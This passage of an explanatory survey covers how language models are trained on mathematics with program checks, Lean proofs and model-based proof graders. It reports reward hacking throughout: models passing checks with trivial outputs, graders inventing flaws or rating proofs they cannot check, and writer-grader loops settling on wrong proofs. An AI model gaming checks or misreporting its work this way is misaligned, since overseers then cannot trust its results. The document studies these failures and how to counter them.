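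Tests that a model can pass without solving the problem are more dangerous. In one number puzzle, the player must make 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 8, using each number once. Both $4 \times 8 - 6 - 2$ and $6 \times 8 / (4-2)$ are valid. A program that evaluated the expression but didn't check which numbers it used would also accept 20 + 4. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case from a logic benchmark, where models had to find a rule that sorts examples into groups. The program checked only whether the examples ended up in the right groups, and one trained model listed the examples instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

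### Learning to integrate from easier integrals

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) trained models on integrals with a numerical check of this kind. The program picks five random points between −10 and 10, compares the two sides of the equation over an interval of length 0.1 around each, and allows a difference of up to 1%. In early runs, models passed the check with trivial outputs such as the integration symbol itself, probably because a program that can evaluate integrals gets the right numbers from a copy of the question. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such outputs.

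Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, was given 110 integrals that were too hard for it, 10 for training and 100 for testing. When it was trained with GRPO directly on the 10 problems, its accuracy never passed 3% and fell to 0 within 30 steps, probably because almost every group of sampled solutions contained only failures. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight has no correct solution 92% of the time.

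The model then generated about 500 variants of each training problem, most of them meant to be easier, and was trained on them. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 1% to 82%. Nobody had to supply answers to the roughly 5,000 variants, because the program could check any answer the model gave.

The variants weren't always easier. One printed example starts from

$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx,$$

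where the fraction simplifies to $1/(x^2+1)$ and the answer is $\arctan x$. Its first "simpler" variant, the integral of $x^2/(x^4+1)$, is considerably harder. About 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, but these only wasted computing time, because no solution to them earned a reward.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way went from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying test of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Further training on variants of each problem it had missed raised the score to 90%, but the scoring was lenient for that result. A problem counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during 100 training steps.

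He and colleagues also tested a reward based on self-verification, which relies on solutions being easier to check than to produce. Accuracy kept improving, without the collapse they had seen with voting and confidence rewards. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

### A separate checker for each false theorem

One program can check every integral, but a counterexample has to meet the conditions of a particular claim. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) therefore built a separate Python checker for each claim. They started with 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one condition at a time, which often makes a theorem false. A language model wrote each checker and proposed a counterexample to test it. After filtering, 4,707 false claims remained.

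For example, every prime above 2 is odd. Without the word "prime", this theorem becomes the false claim that every whole number above 2 is odd. The checker tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining condition (it is above 2) and breaks the conclusion (it isn't odd). Any even number above 2 passes both tests.

Zouak and colleagues compared two rewards. One gives partial credit, with 0.25 for meeting the conditions, 0.65 for breaking the conclusion and 0.10 for the right format. The simpler one gives 1 for breaking the conclusion and 0 otherwise. Both subtract 1 if the program can't read the answer.

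| Proposed counterexample | Above 2? | Not odd? | Partial-credit reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | yes | no | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | no | yes | 0.75 | 1 |

As the last row shows, the simple reward gives full marks to some invalid counterexamples because it ignores the claim's conditions. After training with this reward, Qwen3-4B produced examples that violated the conclusion of 59% of the test claims, but it gave a fully valid counterexample for only 50%.

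Even so, training with either reward raised the share of valid counterexamples from 30% to 50%. Fine-tuning on examples of counterexamples had reached only 35%, and it taught the model to produce a "counterexample" to everything, so the share of a set of true theorems that it recognized as true fell from 27% to zero. After reinforcement learning, the model recognized 65% of them with the simple reward and 34% with partial credit. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, which rewards answers like 9 that look right but refute nothing.

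One of the researchers tested the checkers by judging 177 answers from trained models by hand. The checkers had accepted 101 and rejected 76, with two mistakes in each group, so 97.7% of their decisions were right. That is good for programs written by a language model, but the sample is small and the researcher was not an independent judge.

### Problems whose answers come from running code

*Absolute Zero* also removes the need for a supply of problems. A model writes short Python programs and inputs, and running them gives the outputs. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from example inputs and outputs.

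When the task is to find an input that produces a given output, there are often many right answers. If a program returns the last digit of $x^2$ and the output is 6, then 4, 6 and 16 are all valid inputs. The checker therefore runs the program on the proposed input and accepts it if the output matches, even if the problem was built from a different input. This doesn't work for programs that behave randomly, so the system runs each new program twice and discards it if the results differ.

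The model also earns a reward for posing useful problems. If the share of successful attempts is $\bar r$, the reward is $1 - \bar r$, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. R-Zero's labels came from votes and got worse as its problems got harder, but here the program's output is just as reliable for hard problems as for easy ones.

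Although the training contained no ordinary mathematics problems, average scores on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and from 20.2% to 43.0% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10.9 points to reach 38.4%, while a version trained on 57,000 human-selected problems reached 41.6%. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. Qwen models also improved with random rewards, so some of their gain may have little to do with the problems they posed.

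### Formal proof as a reward

A program can confirm that 103 is prime, but it can't confirm by testing numbers one at a time that there are infinitely many primes. The same difficulty arises when a problem asks for the largest or smallest possible value. Checking that a value is attainable may be easy, but ruling out better ones takes an argument. A program can check that argument if it is written as a formal proof.

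In Lean, the statement that if $P$ and $Q$ are both true, then so are $Q$ and $P$, looks like this:

`∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

A model might attempt this proof:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

The proof takes a proof of $P$, called `hp`, and a proof of $Q$, called `hq`, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts it. If the model had written `⟨hp, hq⟩` at the end, the kernel would have rejected it, because a proof of $P$ would stand where the statement requires a proof of $Q$. For a statement $s$ and an attempt $y$, the reward is

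$$r(s,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts } y \text{ as a proof of } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This requires neither a reference answer nor a reference proof, and two completely different proofs of the same theorem both score 1. It also removes the main weakness of exact-match rewards, since a flawed argument can't score 1 by ending in the right place. (Proofs in ordinary language need a different kind of grader.)

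### How AlphaProof learned from machine-translated problems

The largest published test of this reward is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its 3-billion-parameter network suggests proof steps and estimates how many remain, while a search explores possible continuations. People have written far too few problems in Lean to train such a system, so the team had a language model translate about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean. The model made many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.

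Some translations were wrong and produced false statements, which have no proof. AlphaProof therefore chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean can check it the same way. This let AlphaProof learn even from many bad translations.

The system trained its network on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs and discarded failed attempts. This is close to the loop in *STaR*, with Lean in place of the answer key and a search in place of simple sampling. Each step also carried a one-point penalty, which favored short proofs. If a proof split into branches of three and seven steps, only the longer branch counted, so the reward also favored even splits.

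Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on high-school contest problems (miniF2F), past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and problems from the Putnam, a university contest. The computing times are averages per problem on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
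| 12 hours on one chip | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system they list solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. The extra training in the last two rows resembles *LADDER*. The system generates hundreds of thousands of variants of a hard problem, trains on them, and tries the original again.

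At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after people had translated them into Lean. It took two to three days to solve each one. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

Some of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each problem, a language model proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. Formal proof can therefore help find an answer that nobody supplied, although wrong answers aren't always easy to refute.

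Systems have since moved beyond contest problems to research theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that by October 2, 2026, a prover from the company Axiom Math had produced Lean proofs of 40 of 50 theorems from a leading research journal.

### Rewarding individual proof steps

Lean also reports where a failed proof goes wrong, but a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't include this information. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses it to score each step. Every step of a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error get −0.05, and the step with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The later steps count as errors because they build on a broken argument.

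The method subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary group-relative advantage, but only at the first token of each step, which usually names the proof technique. If two of eight proofs succeed, that token gets $1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48$ in a successful proof. In a failed proof, it gets about −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from there on. Training therefore discourages the sound steps of a failed proof almost as much as the faulty ones.

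With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of miniF2F before training, about 57.9% after training on the outcome alone, and 59.2% after training on step scores as well. On ProofNet, a set of university exercises, it solved about 19% in all three cases. The gains may have been small because Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads towards the goal.

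### Proving the wrong statement

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found several ways for a formal statement to differ from the original.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
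| Unexpected arithmetic | In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. | A true claim can become false, or a false one true. |
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and when equality holds, but the statement includes only the inequality. | The task becomes easier. |
| Contradictory conditions | A condition rules out every shorter repeating pattern, including one of length 0, which always exists. | Any conclusion has a proof. |
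| Error in the original | A formula swaps two variables. | The statement has no proof. |

Their programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five sets. The versions overlap, and most findings are only warnings, such as a division that might be by zero, so this isn't a count of wrong problems. For 398 findings, the programs proved that something was wrong. Half of those came from one set that included unproved assumptions, which a model could cite instead of giving a proof. In the largest set, 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems suggest a fault rate of at least about 2%. Judging the remaining findings takes expertise, and one of the audit's own examples is doubtful, because it treats finite dimension as essential to an exercise on linear maps that is also true without it.

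Faulty statements can make scores too low or too high. When the team corrected 20 statements that had no proof, one model went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. Elsewhere, correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores.

For training, these faults may be less serious than a wrong answer key. Hubert and colleagues argue that any formal statement is a useful exercise, whether or not it matches the original, and a valid proof of the wrong theorem still contains valid reasoning. Contradictory conditions are the exception, since a model could learn to look for a contradiction instead of proving the conclusion. The faults do more harm when someone takes the proof as an answer to the original question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI system that solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he intended.

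Experts also make translation errors. They wrote and reviewed the 50 statements from the *Annals*, and AI models later found such errors in 11 of them. In seven more, the published theorem itself was false as printed because it lacked an assumption. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

Programs can catch some faults in theorem statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the theorem's conditions probably contradict each other. A statement that had passed a check for faithful translation prompted this test.

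The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean had a bug before version 4.20.0 that could make an unfinished proof appear complete, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. AlphaProof guards against this kind of error by rechecking each finished proof separately and allowing only Lean's three standard assumptions.

### Translation, missing mathematics and failed attempts

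Translating problems into Lean takes a lot of computation. For AlphaProof it took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. The translator also needed about 2,500 expert-written examples, and by mid-2024 its first attempt was correct for only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems. Accuracy was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics, where problems often describe games or arrangements in everyday words. Experts also failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on the first day. When *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used Lean to check natural-language answers, the most common outcomes were a missing translation or one that Lean couldn't interpret.

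Lean also depends on Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. When Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, the library lacked basic notions of school geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle, so they couldn't state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean. That gap has since narrowed. In August 2026, a specialized system, *MechGeo* (2026), proved 12 of 14 Olympiad geometry statements in Lean. It found counterexamples to the other two, which were missing assumptions, and proved them after experts corrected them.

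Neither a property check nor Lean helps a model that never succeeds, because GRPO then has no successes to compare with the failures. Easier variants of the problem can help, as they did for integrals. But repeated failure could also mean that the statement is false. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts proved 78% of a sample of new statements that no tested model had proved, so most of the sampled statements were true but too hard for the models.

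## How are models trained to write proofs, which have no final answer?

Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into formal language, and people mostly write proofs in ordinary language. To train a model on ordinary-language proofs, developers use a proof grader, a language model that reads a proof and scores it, with or without a marking scheme that lists what each part of a solution is worth. The score replaces the exact-match reward, and the rest of the training works much as before.

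### What a proof grader must judge

Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes and writes, "Multiply the first $n$ primes together and add 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of those primes, so it is a new and larger prime. Therefore, there are infinitely many primes."

The conclusion is true, but one step is false. The first six primes give

$$2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 + 1 = 30{,}031 = 59 \times 509.$$

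Suppose a proof that there are infinitely many primes claims that multiplying the first $n$ primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. That claim is false, but the repair takes one line, because the result always has a prime factor that isn't among the first $n$ primes. A grader has to find the false step and then decide how much it matters. One examiner might call it a slip, while another might object that the proof's only important step is wrong.

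A grader also has to check that the argument proves the right statement. *QED* (2026), a system of several cooperating models for open problems, sometimes produced plausible proofs of a subtly different claim, for example by restricting the domain or weakening the conclusion. A single grader that had to check everything from the problem statement to the citations repeatedly missed critical errors.

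Even experts don't always agree on a grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. The main measure of agreement in the study is quadratic weighted kappa,

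$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average if their scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

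The experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 language models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only a little. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, and planted errors may be harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

Agreement is also a weaker standard than correctness. If two graders both believe that the product of the first $n$ primes plus 1 is always prime, they will both give full marks to a proof that relies on this false claim. Language models trained on similar text are especially likely to share such mistakes.

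### Training a grader to find real flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained a grader that works without a reference solution, then used it to train a proof writer. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these on a three-level scale:

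- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The grader writes an analysis of a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the output has the right format. Suppose the experts gave the flawed proof about primes 0.5. A grader that also gives 0.5 earns 1, and one that gives 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

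This reward depends only on the score, so the grader could give 0.5, justify it with an invented flaw, such as that the product might be negative, and still earn the full reward. Training could therefore produce a grader whose scores match the experts' but whose criticisms don't help anyone fix the proof.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, in which a second model checks the grader's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses by whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The team trained the second model on those scores and multiplied its verdict into the grader's reward:

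$$R_{\text{grader}} = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented flaw now gets almost no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model also measured that quality, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the rise could come from analyses that get higher ratings without being better.

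Other teams have found similar problems with rewarding only the verdict. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that a grader can start repeating phrases, interrupting itself or giving a verdict with hardly any justification. If the verdict happens to be right, the reward reinforces this behavior, and it becomes more common. *ProofVerifier* therefore adds a separate judge that checks only for such oddities and cancels the reward when it finds them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead gives partial credit, with a reward of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0 depending on how sound the grader's analysis is, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

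### Rewarding a writer for admitting flaws

Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore trained the writer to follow each proof with a self-analysis and its own score $s'$. The grader gives the proof a score $s$ and also rates the quality of the self-analysis as $R_{\text{meta}}$. For a response in the right format, the writer's reward is

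$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The table works out the reward for six cases, assuming that the self-analysis gets the top quality rating.

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
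| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model that wrote it reports the flaw, and 0 if the model rates the proof as correct. A correct proof that the model also rates as correct earns 1. Writing a good proof still matters most, but the reward also encourages the model to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes.

The second term also lets GRPO learn from hard problems when every proof in a group fails. If all eight proofs are fatally flawed, a reward based only on the proof would be 0 for each, and the group would have no effect on the update. If two of the eight include a self-assessment that acknowledges the flaw, those two get a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0. The two then have advantages of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so the update favors accurate self-assessment.

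But the reward measures agreement with the grader, so the grader's mistakes carry over into it. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that reports the flaw earns 0.76, while one that misses or omits it earns 1. Training therefore discourages the writer from reporting flaws that the grader can't detect.

### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and a grader trained on older proofs may miss them. Having experts label every new batch would be slow, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work:

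1. The grader writes many independent analyses of each new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model checks several times whether the flaw is real, and a majority of these checks decides.
3. The procedure looks at the lowest score that any analysis gave. If enough analyses with that score survive the check, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

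Suppose 60 of 64 analyses give the flawed proof about primes full marks, and four give it 0.5 because 30,031 isn't prime. A majority vote would label the proof correct. With this method, the four objections are checked and confirmed, so the label becomes 0.5 if the rule requires only two or three. The method works because it is easier to confirm a specific objection than to think of it. If each analysis has only a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will spot it with probability $1 - 0.9^{64} \approx 0.999$. If the model can't spot the flaw at all, more analyses won't help.

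In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks, but give no figures. In each round, they trained the grader first and then started the writer from the grader's weights, so the two probably miss many of the same errors.

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks. The results were:

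- **International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025:** five of six problems solved, enough for a gold medal.
- **China Mathematical Olympiad 2024:** four problems solved and partial credit on a fifth, also at gold level.
- **Putnam 2024:** 118 of 120 points, when the best human score was 90.

DeepSeek had these proofs marked by mathematical experts rather than the contests' official graders. The two 2024 contests had been public for about a year, so some of their solutions could have been in the training data. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running the system at up to $3,000 per problem.

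### A small model with marking schemes

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar results from a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. They gathered about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems and had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write a 7-point marking scheme for each. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and errors that limit the total to 5.

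With such a scheme, the grader doesn't have to work out what a solution needs, so a cheaper model can do the job. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They compared candidate graders by how closely their group-relative scores matched those of human graders, because GRPO ignores any constant error. If people give three proofs 1, 3 and 5 points and a model gives them 2, 4 and 6, both sets become −2, 0 and +2 after subtracting the mean. On 438 human-graded solutions, GPT-OSS-20B's relative scores were off by an average of 1.21 points with a strict prompt and 1.56 with a simple one. In a separate test, also showing the grader a reference solution made its grading slightly worse.

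The team began with distillation, fine-tuning the small model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. This improved the model's proofs but also made its responses too long. They could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when they failed, although no training example exceeded 45,000. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 proofs per problem and the reward was each proof's score from the marking scheme. To train the model for long problems, the team had it work in stages, summarizing its progress after each one and continuing from the summary.

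| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After distillation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement from training came from distillation. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. It also added 10 points on final-answer problems, which weren't part of the training, so learning to write proofs can also improve a model's answers. But requiring rigor can lower accuracy on such problems. When Qu and colleagues ran QED-Nano with a search procedure that rejects incomplete proofs, its score on final answers fell from 66.3% to 58.3% because the procedure discarded correct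 answers with gaps in their justification.

These results show that a small model can write fairly good Olympiad proofs cheaply. A single attempt takes about 94,000 tokens. Combining many attempts takes about 2 million, but Qu and colleagues estimate that this costs at most a third as much as running Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison leaves out the cost of the large models that the training relied on, one to supply the example proofs and another to write the marking schemes.

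Gemini 3 Pro also graded the two proof benchmarks, including its own entries. An experienced human evaluator reviewed a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear reward hacking, although the model grader sometimes scored proofs slightly too high. The only large disagreement was on Problem 2 of IMO 2025, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation, and gave a much lower score than the grader.

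A marking scheme and a good grader don't help if the model never writes a proof that earns any points. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) instead use the checking to prepare training examples. A model larger than the one being trained attempts each problem, while a third model compares its progress with a human-written reference solution. If the attempt stalls, the program cuts it back to the last useful step, inserts a hint and lets the larger model continue. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the repaired solutions had an average proof score of 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97 when it was fine-tuned on the larger model's unaided attempts. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it held on 33 of 45 problems.

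### Thirty points from the official graders

A better test of a proof system is to have official contest graders mark its work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the chip company NVIDIA entered in IMO 2026. It combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One is the public release, one had further fine-tuning on proofs and gradings, and one had reinforcement learning with a reward like DeepSeek's. Moshkov and colleagues set the weight on self-analysis in their reward to zero, so a system can reach this level without rewarding self-analysis.

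For each problem, the three versions wrote 384 proofs. The two specialized versions each graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 gradings. Otherwise, the system revised the best proofs using the graders' criticisms and tried again, for up to eight rounds. It then used a final round of grading to choose the proof to submit.

The official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. The system got full marks on four of the six problems but only a single point on each of the others, Problems 3 and 6. (This wasn't the best AI result for long. According to La Nación's *La IA obtuvo por primera vez la máxima calificación* (2026), an AI achieved a perfect Olympiad score for the first time that July.)

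The system's own graders had put the total score at about 32. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had a jury of three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, grade the proofs independently, and the jury's total was also about 32. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of graders gave credit to proofs that the officials considered nearly worthless. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot of model-based grading.

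The error was modest. If the other four problems got full marks, a total of 32 leaves about four points for the two bad proofs, instead of the two they earned. The search on both problems continued until time ran out, so the system's graders hadn't accepted either proof as complete. But the jury and the graders were wrong about the same two proofs, so anyone who used the jury to check the graders would have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

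### How strict should a grader be?

Moshkov and colleagues also tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs from their practice problems. They counted a proof as correct if the jury of three models gave it 7 points, so the error rates below don't include mistakes that the jury shares with the graders.

| Graders | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
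| Public version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specialized versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two specialized versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two specialized versions (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Judged by Youden's index, the rule used at the contest looks poor. It has $J = 1 - 0.011 - 0.813 \approx 0.18$, compared with 0.44 for the rule that needs 12 of 16. But $J$ treats the two kinds of error as equally costly, and here they aren't. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, while rejecting a correct proof only delays the system, which keeps the proof and can still submit it. (The test set contained an unusually large share of difficult proofs with high scores, so the rates would be different for ordinary output.)

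The strict rule accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another lost one point for a minor formality. The last scored 0 because it relied on a symmetry that the problem doesn't have, and a counterexample disproves its answer. Three versions of the model had graded that proof eight times each, and all 24 gradings gave it full marks.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, study the general version of this rule, which rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. Suppose each check catches a given flaw with probability $d$ and wrongly objects to a correct proof with probability $f$. If the checks are independent, $n$ of them catch the flaw with probability $1-(1-d)^n$ and pass a correct proof with probability $(1-f)^n$. With $d = 0.3$ and $f = 0.02$, eight checks catch the flaw about 94% of the time and pass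 a correct proof about 85% of the time. Requiring at least five of the eight checks to object would catch the flaw only about 6% of the time, because each check usually misses it.

In the experiments, majority voting hardly improved on a single check, while the pessimistic rule kept improving with more checks. The best version reads the whole proof, then each half and each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw. On 300 Olympiad-level solutions, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that passed from 92% to 86%.

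The rule also helped when a model used it to decide whether to keep revising a proof. Huang and colleagues graded Gemini 3 Pro's IMO 2025 proofs themselves. The model scored 13 of 42 points in single attempts, 17 when it revised until the proof passed 12 checks of the whole text, and 22 when it used the version that examines smaller and smaller parts. That version also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 full checks.

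*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that requiring unanimity makes an accepted proof more likely to be correct, while majority voting recognizes more of the correct proofs and ranks proofs better. It also finds that the best cheap open models agree with human pass/fail grades as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost, which makes repeated checking much more affordable.

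### When writer and grader settle on a wrong proof

Many systems pair a writer with a grader, often a copy of the same model. The grader points out flaws and the writer revises until the grader accepts the proof. Dang and colleagues describe a failure they call a cognitive well, in which the revisions can remove everything the grader objects to and still leave a wrong proof that both copies rate as essentially correct. The result resembles reward hacking in training, although no weights change during this process.

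They cite an example from a 2025 system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang. On 28 of 30 hard problems, its internal grader gave the final proof 7 out of 7 five times in a row, but a separate grader with access to human solutions found that more than half of these proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues trace the failure to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions. In one accepted solution, the system wrote that it hadn't solved the problem and gave proofs of two partial results. A grader that only checks whether each stated result follows from its proof could pass this solution without finding a mistake. When Dang and colleagues ran the system again, they found only this one false success, although the grader they used for that check misses some false successes.

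They take a doubtful step out of the proof and test it separately. The system states the step as a conjecture, writes down its negation and gives both to fresh copies of the model that haven't seen the original argument. For the flawed proof about primes, the conjecture would be that the product of the first $n$ primes, plus 1, is always prime. A copy trying to prove the negation only has to find a counterexample, such as 30,031. The writer then receives the disproof and has to look for another approach.

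With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 55% on the 30 hard problems. Without the separate tests, it scored 34.3%, even with a large token budget for every problem. A later version with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.6% at about $9 per problem, according to the benchmark's own model grader. The method works only if the system picks the right step to test and a fresh copy can determine whether that step is correct, so it could still miss an error that every copy accepts as obviously true.

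Dang and colleagues also found that the grader that best matches human scores may not be the best to use during a search. Giving their strict grader sample solutions raised its agreement with human score categories from 28.1% to 49.8%. It also raised the share of flawed proofs it accepted from 17.2% to 26.9%, and the whole system appeared to do worse.

A shared blind spot is easier to correct with evidence from outside the models. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains graders on ordinary-language proofs in which each step has a label based on Lean. For a flawed proof, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps that the grader accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it finds. Suppose one of ten steps is wrong. A grader that calls every step correct gets $1 \times 0 = 0$. One that finds the wrong step but also rejects one of the nine correct steps gets $\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1 \approx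 0.89$. This rewards graders for locating the error, but the labels still depend on the steps being translated into Lean correctly.

### Where experts are still needed

DeepSeek began labeling proofs automatically only after experts had scored both proofs and analyses of proofs. The models learned from those scores what to count as a serious flaw. Experts are also the main check on errors that model graders share. NVIDIA's two sets of graders both gave a total of 32, and without the official IMO marks their agreement would have looked like confirmation. After the contest, the system kept searching and found a better proof for Problem 6. Moshkov and colleagues again turned to human mathematicians, who gave it 4 of 7 points.

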